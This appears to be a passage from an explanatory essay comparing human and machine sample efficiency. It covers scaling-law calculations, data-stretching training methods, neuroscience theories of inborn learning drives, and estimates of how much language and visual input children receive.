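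Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the size term in its loss is 0.081 and the data term is 0.075. A model with unlimited parameters would have no size term, so it could match Chinchilla's loss with a data term equal to the sum of the two, about 0.157, which takes about 190 billion tokens. A network with the brain's 150 trillion parameters would need about 210 billion. Under this law, then, a network as large as the brain gets almost all the benefit that size can bring, but still needs about a thousand times as many tokens as a person gets to match a model from 2022.

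Dwarkesh concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether", and says that different constants would not change the nature of the result. This can be checked. The saving grows as b shrinks, but it never exceeds e^(1/a), which is about 18 with the corrected value of a. Extra parameters could save a factor of 100,000 only if a were below 0.087, a quarter of its fitted value.

### What the law leaves out

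One objection to this conclusion is that the derivation starts from a model with the ideal balance of size and data. Developers often train a smaller model on much more data than that balance calls for, because it will be cheaper to run. Extra parameters would help such a model far more than they would help a balanced one. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, the corrected law implies that extra parameters could cut the data needed by a factor of about 170, to 90 billion tokens. That is still 450 times as many as a person gets, and the large saving mostly reflects how much data the small model used in the first place.

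Another argument is that the comparison with humans may understate the sample efficiency of machines, meaning how little data they need to reach a given level of skill. A leading language model has some knowledge of far more subjects than any one person, so matching a single person might take much less text than developers use. The true gap is therefore probably smaller than the ratio between the amounts of data each learns from, although it is hard to say by how much.

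The law could also be wrong for the brain, because a person has about 750,000 synapses for every token of language, a ratio far outside the range of the experiments. But the limited evidence does not favour the brain-size argument, since large networks with very little data did worse than the law predicts. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five models, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because the formula could not fit them. Some of these had errors up to 70% higher than other models that used similar amounts of computation.

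Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, confirmed that the Chinchilla formula is least accurate where size and data are most out of balance. The formula treats the two as independent, but they found that increasing both together reduces the error by more than the formula allows. Their replacement raises the sum of the two terms to a power, k:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

This made predictions beyond the range of the fitted models considerably more accurate. It does not make the brain-size argument work, however, because two models still have the same error whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal, whatever the value of k. The formula for the saving therefore changes only in its exponents. With the values that Videau and colleagues found on their two full sets of training runs, unlimited parameters would save a factor of about 2.7 or 7.7.

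The most promising reply is that the law describes only one way of training. Its data term assumes a single pass through the text, and Hoffmann and colleagues say that their results hold across datasets only under that condition. They also urge researchers to look for methods that raise the exponents. The constants therefore describe a training method that was common in 2022 and do not limit what a neural network can learn from a given amount of text. The brain could be a large general network that learns by a much better method.

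Proponents of this reply give up the original argument, because they accept that size alone cannot explain human efficiency and that humans must be on a different curve. But they deny that a different curve requires specialised subsystems. Whether the reply succeeds depends on how much more a model can learn from a fixed amount of data with a better recipe.

### Spending computation to stretch data

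AI companies had little reason to find out while they could always collect more text. Now that their computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text, many researchers are working on it.

The obvious method is to use the same text more than once. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh data, but that the benefit of further passes drops off quickly. This limit seems to be worse for large models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) measured how much a repeated or paraphrased token is worth compared with a new one, using models of up to 600 million parameters. Each such token was worth less as the researchers added more of them, and computation became a poorer substitute for data as models grew. If that continues at larger sizes, it weakens the case that a brain-sized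 network could make up for a small amount of text by rereading it.

Repetition stops helping because the network begins to memorise the text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Regularisation techniques discourage this, for example by constantly pulling the parameters towards zero. Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random parameters. They make different mistakes, so averaging their predictions cancels out some of the mistakes.

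*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined these techniques and examined how well they would work with no limit on computation. The researchers used 200 million tokens, the same as Dwarkesh's estimate for a person growing up. With ordinary training, networks that were too large or made too many passes over the text got worse. With regularisation strong enough for each network's size, larger networks kept getting better, and ensembles improved the results further. From the trend, the researchers estimated that the best combination would do as well as ordinary training on 5.17 times as much text. They also trained a single network, an eighth of the size of an ensemble, that kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage, so a learner would not need a whole ensemble to benefit.

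This is the closest thing to a direct test of the reply, and the result is modest. With as much language as a person encounters and unlimited computation, the method would match ordinary training on about a billion tokens. Leading models are trained on at least ten thousand times as many tokens.

The best result so far on a small, fixed body of text comes from Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*. They trained networks of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of web text. Their method alternates between large training adjustments, which push a network towards a new solution, and small ones, which let it settle, and it saves a copy of the network after each cycle. Each new copy learns from both the text and the previous copy's predictions, which carry extra information because they give a probability for every possible next token. Finally, the method combines the copies' predictions,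 using held-back text to decide how much weight each copy gets.

After 960 passes, the combined networks predicted new text as well as a standard model would with 12.9 times as much data. On three sets of questions about simple science and everyday physical tasks, the equivalent figure was about 16 times. These gains were large, but returns diminished sharply. A plain ensemble with 256 passes already matched what a standard model would do with about 10 times as much data. The new method raised this to about 12 times with the same number of passes, and nearly quadrupling the passes raised it only to 12.9. The final system still correctly answered only about half of the questions in ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science.

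Making 960 passes also means processing 96 billion tokens, and no child goes over each sentence that many times. For a similar reason, BabyLM, a competition on child-sized data, limits entrants to the equivalent of ten passes (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*). *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that getting the lowest possible error from a fixed body of text can require a prohibitive number of training steps, and adding more computers would not help because the steps have to happen one after another.

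A different approach is to make new training text. Zitong Yang and colleagues introduced one such method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, in 2025. A program finds pairs of related documents in the training data. A model then learns to write one document of each pair from the other, and its output becomes extra training material. The idea is that two articles about the same thing have something in common that a model misses when it trains on each separately. In tests with models of 3 and 6 billion parameters, the method produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that the researchers got from 20 times as much real text.

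Lee and colleagues (2026) went further and began training with data that contain no language. They used cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. Each example followed a different random rule, so a network could predict the next step only by working out the rule from the preceding ones. Networks that started with about 160 million tokens of this material later learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Starting with ten times as much web text helped less. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the parts of the network that relate different positions in the input.

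This experiment matters for the wider debate because it gave a network a useful inductive bias that nobody had designed in detail and that was unrelated to objects, people or grammar. The network apparently learned a general tendency to look for the rule behind a sequence. The gain is small, but supporters of general methods would want evolution to have prepared the brain in this way.

### How much of the gap is left

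These gains overlap, so simply multiplying them would be wrong. Mandal and colleagues' 12.9-fold gain already includes repeated passes, regularisation and an ensemble, and probably much of the benefit of size, since each network had 18 parameters per token of text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* describes regularisation, ensembles and preliminary training on artificial data as "competing answers to one question". On its own, the 12.9-fold gain reduces a 100,000-fold gap to about 7,800-fold.

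The most generous assumption is that the gains from these methods don't overlap at all. Unlimited parameters would then contribute a factor of 7.1, the best result on questions a factor of 16, and cellular automata a factor of 1.6. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining might contribute about 6, if 60% of the improvement from 20 times as much text is worth 20^0.6 times as much text. The product is about 1,100, which would leave a gap of about 90. The real gap must be well above that. So known methods cover between one and three of the five factors of ten, probably closer to one.

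To explain the rest, a supporter of scale needs a method that produces a sudden jump rather than a series of small gains. Gwern (2024) proposes one in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. A network with far more parameters than the data seem to justify would be trained on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset, with very large adjustments at each step. The large adjustments would stop the network from settling on solutions that depend on memorising details. It would perform badly for most of the training, then be "catapulted" into a solution that works much more generally. Some networks are known to begin generalising suddenly, long after they seem to have stopped learning, an effect called grokking.

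Gwern thinks this could explain why people forget most of what they read and yet understand it better than language models do. It would also mean that the brain's size is essential, but only in combination with the right training. The networks of Mandal and colleagues had some of the same features, including many more parameters than tokens and adjustments that repeatedly grew and shrank. They improved gradually, but were about a thousand times smaller than the networks Gwern has in mind. He suggests training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps and testing them on arithmetic and small images. He rates the idea as "unlikely" to be right.

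## The view that people inherit a better way of learning

Supporters of the third view agree with Dwarkesh that people are on a different scaling curve from language models. They think this is because evolution gave people a good general method of learning and inborn drives that direct it towards what is worth learning. On this view, a newborn has little built-in knowledge and no separate reasoning modules, so step 3 of the argument is true and most of step 4 is false. Supporters disagree about which part of the inheritance saves the most data.

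### A learner and a teacher in one brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has developed one of the most detailed versions of this view. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of an online series last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain according to whether a part "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs start as useless noise and improve only with experience. He estimates that more than 90% of the brain's volume learns this way, including the cortex (the folded outer layer), the hippocampus and the cerebellum. He calls these parts the Learning Subsystem. The rest, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, is the Steering Subsystem, which genes wire up in advance.

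The Steering Subsystem does some things without learning. Mice, for example, seem to have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, often a bird, and makes them run away. But the Steering Subsystem also sends rewards and error signals to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes thinks that human and squirrel cortexes run roughly similar algorithms, and that squirrels learn to bury nuts while people learn to win status mainly because their brainstems reward different things.

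It is hard to see how fixed circuits could reward anything as abstract as status. Genes cannot specify which brain cells will come to represent a friend, a debt or a spider, because those cells acquire their meaning during life. Byrnes's answer is a set of learned predictors that he calls Thought Assessors. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explained them with an example in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025):

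1. Something small and dark scuttles towards a child. The Steering Subsystem, which has a crude visual system of its own, makes the child flinch.
2. A group of cells in the Learning Subsystem tries to predict the flinch a moment in advance, using whatever else is active in the brain.
3. Connections that help the prediction get stronger and the others fade, so the cells that represent spiders end up linked to the flinch.
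4. Years later, someone says "there's a spider on your back". The same cells become active and the person feels afraid, although nothing in the genes refers to sentences.

A simple inborn rule about small, fast, dark things can therefore come to cover situations it does not describe. There may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors, each for a different inborn reaction.

### Rewards as evolution's main discovery

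Marblestone thinks such training signals were the most important thing evolution produced. He argues in Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have neglected what a network should learn to do well. They mostly use mathematically simple measures of success, such as the error in predicting the next token. Evolution may have produced many different measures for different parts of the brain, some of which switch on only at a certain age, so that together they work like a school curriculum.

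A model that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman published in 2012 illustrates how this could save data. Their simulated infant had a simple inborn detector for events in which one moving thing makes another move. The first thing is usually a hand, so the detector in effect labels pictures of hands. If the infant can also detect faces from birth, it can then learn to tell where people are looking, by assuming that they tend to look towards their hands. Knowing where people look makes it easier to learn from them. The two simple detectors replace the labelled pictures that engineers would normally need for each of these steps.

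There is also evidence that brains contain elaborate teaching signals. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone explains this by arguing that a learning algorithm can consist of a few kinds of cell repeated many times, whereas each hard-wired reaction needs cells that chemically recognise the right partners. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine cell, and each kind sends signals to a different compartment of the fly's learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine cells respond to whether a note came out closer to the song the bird has memorised from an older bird. These signals stop when the bird sings to a mate.

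None of this measures how much data the signals save. The songbird still has to practise thousands of times. Marblestone admits that much of Byrnes's theory is unproven and that testing it properly might take very large brain-mapping projects.

Curiosity is the drive best supported by experiments on machines. In some Atari games, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, rewards are so rare that a program exploring at random almost never gets one and has nothing to learn from. Agent57, a program that also rewards itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used set, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. Curiosity made the games learnable, but the program still needed vastly more play than a person does.

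Byrnes gives rewards a smaller role than Marblestone does. He thinks an AGI would need a curiosity drive, at least early in training, and probably something that draws its attention to people and speech, because a purely curious system might spend forever finding patterns in clouds. He doubts that it would need social instincts, since high-functioning sociopaths lack some of these and still understand the world. He attributes most of the human advantage to the cortex's learning algorithm, which nobody has worked out. Byrnes notes that the telencephalon, which overlaps heavily with the parts that learn from scratch, makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. That pattern fits his theory, but it fits about equally well with the theory that people are clever because they have very large networks.

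The Steering Subsystem is a specialised subsystem, so this view partly supports step 4, and Byrnes's claim about curiosity is a mild form of step 5. But the parts he has in mind determine what is worth learning and don't do the planning or reasoning, where supporters of built-in systems expect to find most of the specialisation.

### Sutskever on generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks AI models lack something more basic than rewards. In a 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and later has the better career. He thinks models are like the first student because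 companies train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

Sutskever also argued that evolved knowledge cannot explain all of this. People see and move very well, and their ancestors needed to do both for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution could have supplied a great deal of ready-made skill. But people also quickly and reliably learn mathematics and programming, which their ancestors never needed. He concluded that people may "have just better machine learning, period".

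The argument is suggestive, but it leaves out what people learn before they start programming. A student starting a first programming course has nearly two decades of practice in following instructions, keeping track of things and noticing mistakes. Fast progress in a new field could come from that foundation, which could itself depend on inborn knowledge. Showing that the learning method itself is better would require comparing a person with a machine that has a similar foundation.

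One part of his answer is the value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. According to Sutskever, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning was to let the model take thousands of steps, grade the result, and apply the same grade to every step. With a value function, V, a learner can get feedback after each step:

surprise = reward + V(new situation) − V(old situation)

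Suppose a chess player with a 60% chance of winning carelessly loses a piece, which cuts the chance to 30%. There is no reward yet, so the surprise is 0 + 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, and the player can learn from the mistake without finishing the game. The responses of some dopamine cells closely match this quantity. Sutskever thinks learner drivers improve within about ten hours because their sense of how badly they are driving gives them this sort of feedback all the time.

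Sutskever suspects that emotions are part of the human value function. As evidence, he recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. This is a single case, and it concerns making decisions more than learning from few examples. Sutskever also said that anything a value function can do can be done without one, only more slowly. He has opinions about the deeper reason people generalise better, but said that circumstances made it hard to discuss them in detail.

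### Was evolution our pretraining?

People often respond to comparisons between children and language models by saying that evolution was our pretraining. On this view, a newborn is like a model that has already learned from a huge amount of data, so it is unfair to compare a child's experience with all the data used to train a model from random parameters.

Taken literally, this cannot be right, because the results of the pretraining would have to fit into the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. There are four possibilities for each, which is 2 bits of information:

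3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

Dwarkesh gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, which allows one byte per base pair. At either size, only part of the genome concerns the brain, since DNA also carries instructions for every other organ and for keeping cells alive. A language model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 10 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, about 13,000 times as much as the whole genome. Even if the entire genome were used to describe the brain's 150 trillion synapses, it would have only one bit for every 25,000 of them.

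The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). He argued that genes must encode rules for wiring a brain rather than a list of connections. But he also thought most animal behaviour depends more on innate wiring than on clever learning, which is closer to the view that intelligence needs built-in systems.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested how much innate ability could pass through such a bottleneck. They used a small network as the "genome". It took labels for two cells in a larger network and produced the strength of the connection between them, so it stored a rule for the connections instead of each connection. This method could compress several standard networks by several orders of magnitude. Before any further learning, the rebuilt networks sometimes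 performed almost as well as fully trained ones. On harder problems, they were also a better starting point for learning something new.

The size of the genome is therefore weaker evidence than it appears from the raw figures, because evolution could have stored a useful starting point in compressed form. Evolution is much less likely to have stored anything like the contents of a language model, because most of what a model learns from text is particular facts. These compress badly, and many concern things that did not exist when the genes evolved.

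Dwarkesh's second answer to the pretraining reply does not depend on the genome. He argues that even a pretrained model needs a great many examples to learn each new skill, whereas an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. This is a fair point about training, but models can also learn from their prompts. They often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example, or use a new programming tool correctly after reading the instructions once.

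The more defensible version of the reply is that evolution searched for a good learner. Each animal's life was one trial, and billions of trials produced a fairly short recipe for learning. This explains why the recipe could be so good, but not what it contains.

### What a small genome can carry

Wiring rules take up little space in the genome if the same pattern repeats. The cortex has about 100 million similar units, and a rule for one can serve for the others. Marblestone compares this to the code for a neural network, which is barely longer for eight layers than for three. Repetition may also explain how human brains grew so much in a short time, since a few genetic changes could produce more of what was already there.

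Drives could also be compact. Marblestone and his interviewer imagine each inborn reward as something like a line of computer code. A thousand such lines of 100 characters each would take up 100 kilobytes, or about 0.01% of the genome's capacity.

The genome must also specify how synapses change with experience, and this learning rule might be better than the one AI developers use. Artificial neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error to calculate how much each parameter contributed to it. The brain almost certainly does not do exactly this, since signals would have to travel back through the network in a way that seems impossible for cells. But the known alternatives that cells could carry out generally do no better on computers, and often do worse. Engineers have also spent years looking for better ways to adjust parameters, but a method called Adam is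 still widely used after more than a decade, and newer ones such as Muon have brought only moderate gains. A much better rule could exist, but there is little sign of one so far.

People could also inherit the order in which parts of the brain learn, which a genome could store in very few bits. When the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly simulated how the visual cortex develops, the model learned only if the pathway that tracks objects' locations finished learning before the pathway that identifies objects was connected.

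Genes can even supply training data. Before a mammal's eyes work, waves of activity spread across its retinas and into the brain. Ge and colleagues found in 2021 that for a short period in newborn mice, these waves move much as the scene moves across the eyes of an animal walking forwards. When the researchers disrupted the direction of the waves, cells that detect motion developed differently. The young brain seems to train on a rough simulation of what it will soon see. This resembles the experiment in which networks learned language faster after training on cellular automata.

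Researchers disagree about how much the waves contribute. One argument for their importance is that they change from coarse patterns to detailed ones as the brain develops, so they can supply what each stage needs, while input from the outside world doesn't adjust to those stages. Byrnes thinks the waves may save only a few days of development. They contain little information compared with an adult brain, and babies still have to learn language and most other things from real experience. Nobody has yet shown that a brain could not learn the same things from ordinary sights a little later.

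### Learning inside a world model

The leading candidate for the better method is model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict the results of its actions and then practises on those predictions. Ordinary reinforcement learning is model-free, so the system learns only from actions it has tried. The brain probably uses both methods. Marblestone thinks that the basal ganglia, which lie deep in the brain, learn simple habits in a model-free way, while the cortex learns a model of the world that includes predictions about rewards.

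A typical model-based program repeats this cycle:

1. It acts for a while and stores what it saw, what it did, and what reward followed.
2. It trains a world model to predict the next situation and reward from the present situation and a possible action.
3. It starts from a stored situation and uses the world model to imagine the results of different sequences of actions.
4. It adds up the rewards it expects along each sequence, plus the value of the situation at the end.
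5. It uses the totals to choose what to do, or to train the part of the program that chooses.
6. It acts again and corrects the world model wherever the predictions were wrong.

For a sequence of n actions, the total in the fourth step is

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + V(situation after n actions).

Suppose a program simulates two turns in a maze. Turning left brings no predicted reward on the way and leads to a place with a value of 0.2. Turning right brings a predicted reward of 0.1 and leads to a place with a value of 0.7. The totals are 0.2 and 0.8, so the program turns right without having tried either. (Most programs also give less weight to later rewards, which this example ignores.) A single real experience can be the starting point for thousands of simulated ones, so the method needs less real data.

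EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, shows how well this can work. They tested it on 26 Atari games with 100,000 actions in each, or about two hours of play. The program considers a small sample of possible actions, imagines where each would lead, and concentrates its remaining effort on the most promising ones. It also goes back over old experience with its improved model and learns from it again. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human reference player scores 1, its median score was 1.29. It beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games, but the results varied enormously:

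| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The program did best in games where quick reactions bring frequent rewards, and worst in games where a player must explore for a long time before getting any reward. On nine of the games, including Frostbite, the human score was also higher than that of every rival neural network in the comparison.

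These results complicate the third view. EfficientZero V2 starts with random parameters, yet it learns many simple games at least as fast as a person. People remain far ahead mostly in games where it helps to know what a ladder or a key is for. When Dubey and colleagues hid that kind of information, people became slow and clumsy too. Much of the human advantage in Atari may therefore come from what people already know, and less from a better way of learning.

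Dreamer 4, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), applied the idea to Minecraft, where a player has to make thousands of decisions to get a diamond. The program learned a simulation of the game from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised entirely inside the simulation. It became the first program to get diamonds without playing the real game during training, and did much better than earlier systems that learned from 100 times as much data. It also learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions when only 100 of the hours included a record of the keys and mouse movements. That is encouraging, because people mostly see others act without feeling what their muscles do. But 2,500 hours is more than 100 days of continuous play, far more than a person needs.

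Byrnes objects more generally to counting such programs as efficient learners. AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself, trained on about 40 million games. Even if it had learned the rules from only 100 real games and simulated the rest, Byrnes would still count the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns. A person who imagined one game a minute without sleeping would need 76 years to finish. Byrnes finds it implausible that the brain runs simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, as others have suggested.

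Byrnes also proposes a comparison that gives a machine the same head start as a teenager. A general learning program would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then have 30 hours to learn to drive a real car. He argues that no existing algorithm could do this, because companies would have used such an easy method if it worked. Waymo and Tesla already train their driving software in learned world models, so adding a world model has not been enough.

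One possible explanation is that the finished network has to fit in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. A brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses. An algorithm that learned to drive in 30 hours might exist but be too large to install. This weakens Byrnes's argument, although a company could still have demonstrated such a system in a data centre.

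### How much computation a better method would need

Byrnes expects AGI to need surprisingly little computation. He believes that it will come from an algorithm resembling the one in the cortex, and guesses that a single consumer graphics card will be enough both to run it at human speed and to train it from scratch. He estimates that training will take about a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. Chinchilla, one of those models, took about 6 × 10²³ operations, so a thousandth would be 6 × 10²⁰. A card that performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could finish in about 23 days.

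His critics draw the opposite lesson from EfficientZero and Dreamer. These programs need less experience because they do more computation on each piece of it, by simulating outcomes, planning and reusing stored experience. Most methods for getting more out of a fixed amount of text also use more computation. The critics therefore expect a machine that learns as efficiently as a person to need more computation than today's models.

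Rough estimates of the brain's computation and memory also suggest that the graphics card may not be enough. If a person's brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations over a lifetime of learning, the card would need about 32 years to perform as many. Storing one byte for each of 150 trillion synapses would take 150 terabytes, thousands of times as much memory as a consumer card has. Byrnes can reply that these estimates rest on too many assumptions about what the brain's activity is for. He considers it controversial whether synapse strengths are the brain's adjustable parameters at all.

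The small size of the genome does not support Byrnes's estimate, because it limits only the length of the recipe for a brain. A short recipe can still take an enormous amount of work to carry out, as the short code that trains a large language model does. His estimate depends mostly on his own theory of what the cortex computes. There are dozens of competing theories, and nobody has turned any of them into a program that can do what the cortex does. Existing programs are evidence for his critics' view, though they cannot rule out an algorithm that nobody has found.

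### The companies looking for it

Investors are funding several companies to look for more efficient ways to learn. Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion in October 2026 to train AI with less data and less computation. The deal valued it at $6 billion, four times its January valuation, according to Stanciuc's *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (2026). According to DoNews' *Flapping Airplanes获10亿美元A轮融资* (2026), its approach draws on how animals learn, and it was spending all its money on long-term research and had no commercial product.

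When Sutskever was interviewed, SSI had raised $3 billion. He said this would buy enough computation to show whether the company's ideas were right, since the original transformer needed no more than 64 of the graphics chips available in 2017. He imagines the result as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. The Astera Institute, which employs Byrnes, is funding work based on the neuroscientist Doris Tsao's ideas about vision. In this work, researchers design a network around the assumption that surfaces enclose objects and can hide one another. The project is partly a return to built-in knowledge, and Marblestone mentioned it as a way to build vision systems that need less training.

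## How much people take in, and how good it is

On all three views, people learn from far less input than machines do. Step 1 of the argument adds the claim that human input is poor. Both claims depend on what children hear and see, which researchers have measured in some detail.

### Counting words

Researchers in Denver put small recorders in the clothes of 329 children between two months and four years old, and used software to estimate how many words adults spoke nearby. The average was about 12,700 words in a 12-hour day, which adds up to 14 million by the age of three. This includes talk between adults but not television. After the first few months, the daily count hardly changed with the child's age.

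Other counts are similar, though families differ widely. *Growing Up in a Digital World* reports an average of 17,267 words a day for 84 children, ranging from about 4,000 to 34,000. According to *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior*, earlier home studies found averages of 972 to 2,729 words an hour. Dwarkesh's estimate of 200 million words by adulthood assumes 2,000 an hour, which is within that range. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives a rough upper limit of 30 to 40 million words by age three. The BabyLM competition's larger dataset has 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by age 13.

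Published training set sizes for large open models range from about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 to about 40 trillion, including some images, for its Llama 4 Scout. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is equivalent to about 11 to 30 trillion words.

| Person | Words heard or read | How many times larger the training set is |
|---|---|---|
| Average child in the Denver recordings, age 3 | 14 million | 800,000 to 2 million |
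| Child near the upper limit, age 3 | 35 million | 320,000 to 860,000 |
| Child aged 13 | 100 million | 110,000 to 300,000 |
| Adult, by Dwarkesh's estimate | 200 million | 56,000 to 150,000 |
| Keen reader aged 20, by Frank's upper estimate | 400 million | 28,000 to 75,000 |
| 20-year-old who hears little and does not read, by Frank's lower estimate | 30 million | 375,000 to 1 million |

The comparison with adults is the fairest, because leading models do adult work. It gives a gap of around 100,000-fold for a typical person. Frank's earlier estimate was lower, partly because training sets were smaller in 2023. He also warned that some of the apparent difference between children and models comes from how they are tested. Psychologists usually give children simple tasks with plenty of help, while language models are often tested on hard reasoning problems.

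The bottom row of the table matters most for step 1, because people who hear very little still become generally intelligent. Cristia and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Tsimane, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, spent less than one minute per daylight hour talking one-on-one to children under four. At 150 words a minute, that would be at most about 2 million words by the age of three.

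These children also hear other people's conversations. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* compares three other small-scale societies:

| Community | Speech to the child, minutes per hour | Surrounding speech, minutes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Shipibo-Konibo | 3.9 | 16.3 |
| Tseltal Maya | 3.6 | 21.1 |
| Yélî Dnye | 3.1 | 35.9 |

Children can evidently learn a good deal in such conditions. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* used gaze to test whether Tseltal infants aged 5 to 15 months, whose mothers carried them on their backs for most of the day, recognised common nouns. Hearing little speech may still have drawbacks. *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing* found that Tsimane children and adults were worse at repeating made-up words than people in earlier studies elsewhere. The researchers interpret this cautiously, because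 the studies differed in many ways.

A word count also hides how much children's learning speeds up. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow as a power of the child's age:

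odds ∝ age^κ

κ measures how much children's word learning accelerates with age. It would be 1 if every word heard counted equally, but Frank found average values between 10.6 and 13.3. With κ at 11, a word that a child has a 2% chance of saying at 16 months has a 64% chance at 24 months. With κ at 1, the chance would rise only to 3%. Small language models showed no such acceleration, even when Frank trained them on speech to children.

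The acceleration could come from the maturing brain, or from children using the words they know to work out new ones. Simple changes in how parents talk are an unlikely explanation, since parents do not usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level. The evidence comes from fitting curves to parents' reports, and some of the acceleration may be in speaking rather than understanding. But if Frank is right, part of human learning efficiency develops in early childhood, so a newborn may not yet have the better learning method that supporters of the third view describe.

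### Counting what the eyes send

LeCun argues that word counts leave out nearly everything a child learns from. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimates that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, which allows 10 bytes a second for each of 2 million fibres. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds:

2 × 10⁷ bytes per second × 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

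LeCun compared this with the text used to train a language model, which he put at 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By this count, a four-year-old has received more than 50 times as much data as the model, and step 1 is wrong about scarcity.

LeCun's estimate for the optic nerve is about eight times too high. It allows 80 bits a second per fibre, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question and eight bits make a byte. For *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), Koch, McLean and colleagues showed films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded the signals from individual cells. Different types of cell sent 6 to 13 bits a second on average, and the guinea pig eye's roughly 100,000 output cells together sent about 875,000. A human eye has about a million such cells, so it would send around 10 million bits a second, or about 10 per fibre.

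It also counts both eyes in full, although they see mostly the same things. If the second eye adds only 20%, the total is 12 million bits a second. A child has been awake for about 200 million seconds by the age of 12:

1.2 × 10⁷ bits per second × 2 × 10⁸ seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits = 300 terabytes

The same calculation gives 86 terabytes by the age of four, less than a tenth of LeCun's original figure. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun has since lowered his estimate of a four-year-old's visual data to about 100 terabytes, roughly equal to all the text on the internet.

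Even the corrected total depends on where in the visual system we measure. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the light-sensing cone cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, most of which the retina discards. *The restless brain* gives a much lower figure for the optic nerve than Koch and colleagues do, and reports that only about 10,000 bits a second reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives the signal. Zheng and Meister also estimate that people use only about 10 bits a second to guide their actions.

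| Where the information is measured | Bits per second | Total by age 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Cone cells of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1,600,000,000 | 40,000 terabytes |
| Optic nerves (LeCun's first estimate) | 160,000,000 | 4,000 terabytes |
| Optic nerves (based on Koch and colleagues) | 12,000,000 | 300 terabytes |
| Optic nerve (*The restless brain*) | 1,000,000 | 25 terabytes |
| Input layer of the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | 0.25 terabytes |
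| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 0.00025 terabytes |

For comparison, 40 trillion tokens take up about 80 terabytes at 2 bytes each. Depending on the row, a 12-year-old has received from a few millionths as much data as a large language model to 500 times as much. The estimate based on Koch and colleagues gives nearly four times as much. A full comparison would also have to count the pictures and video that many models train on.

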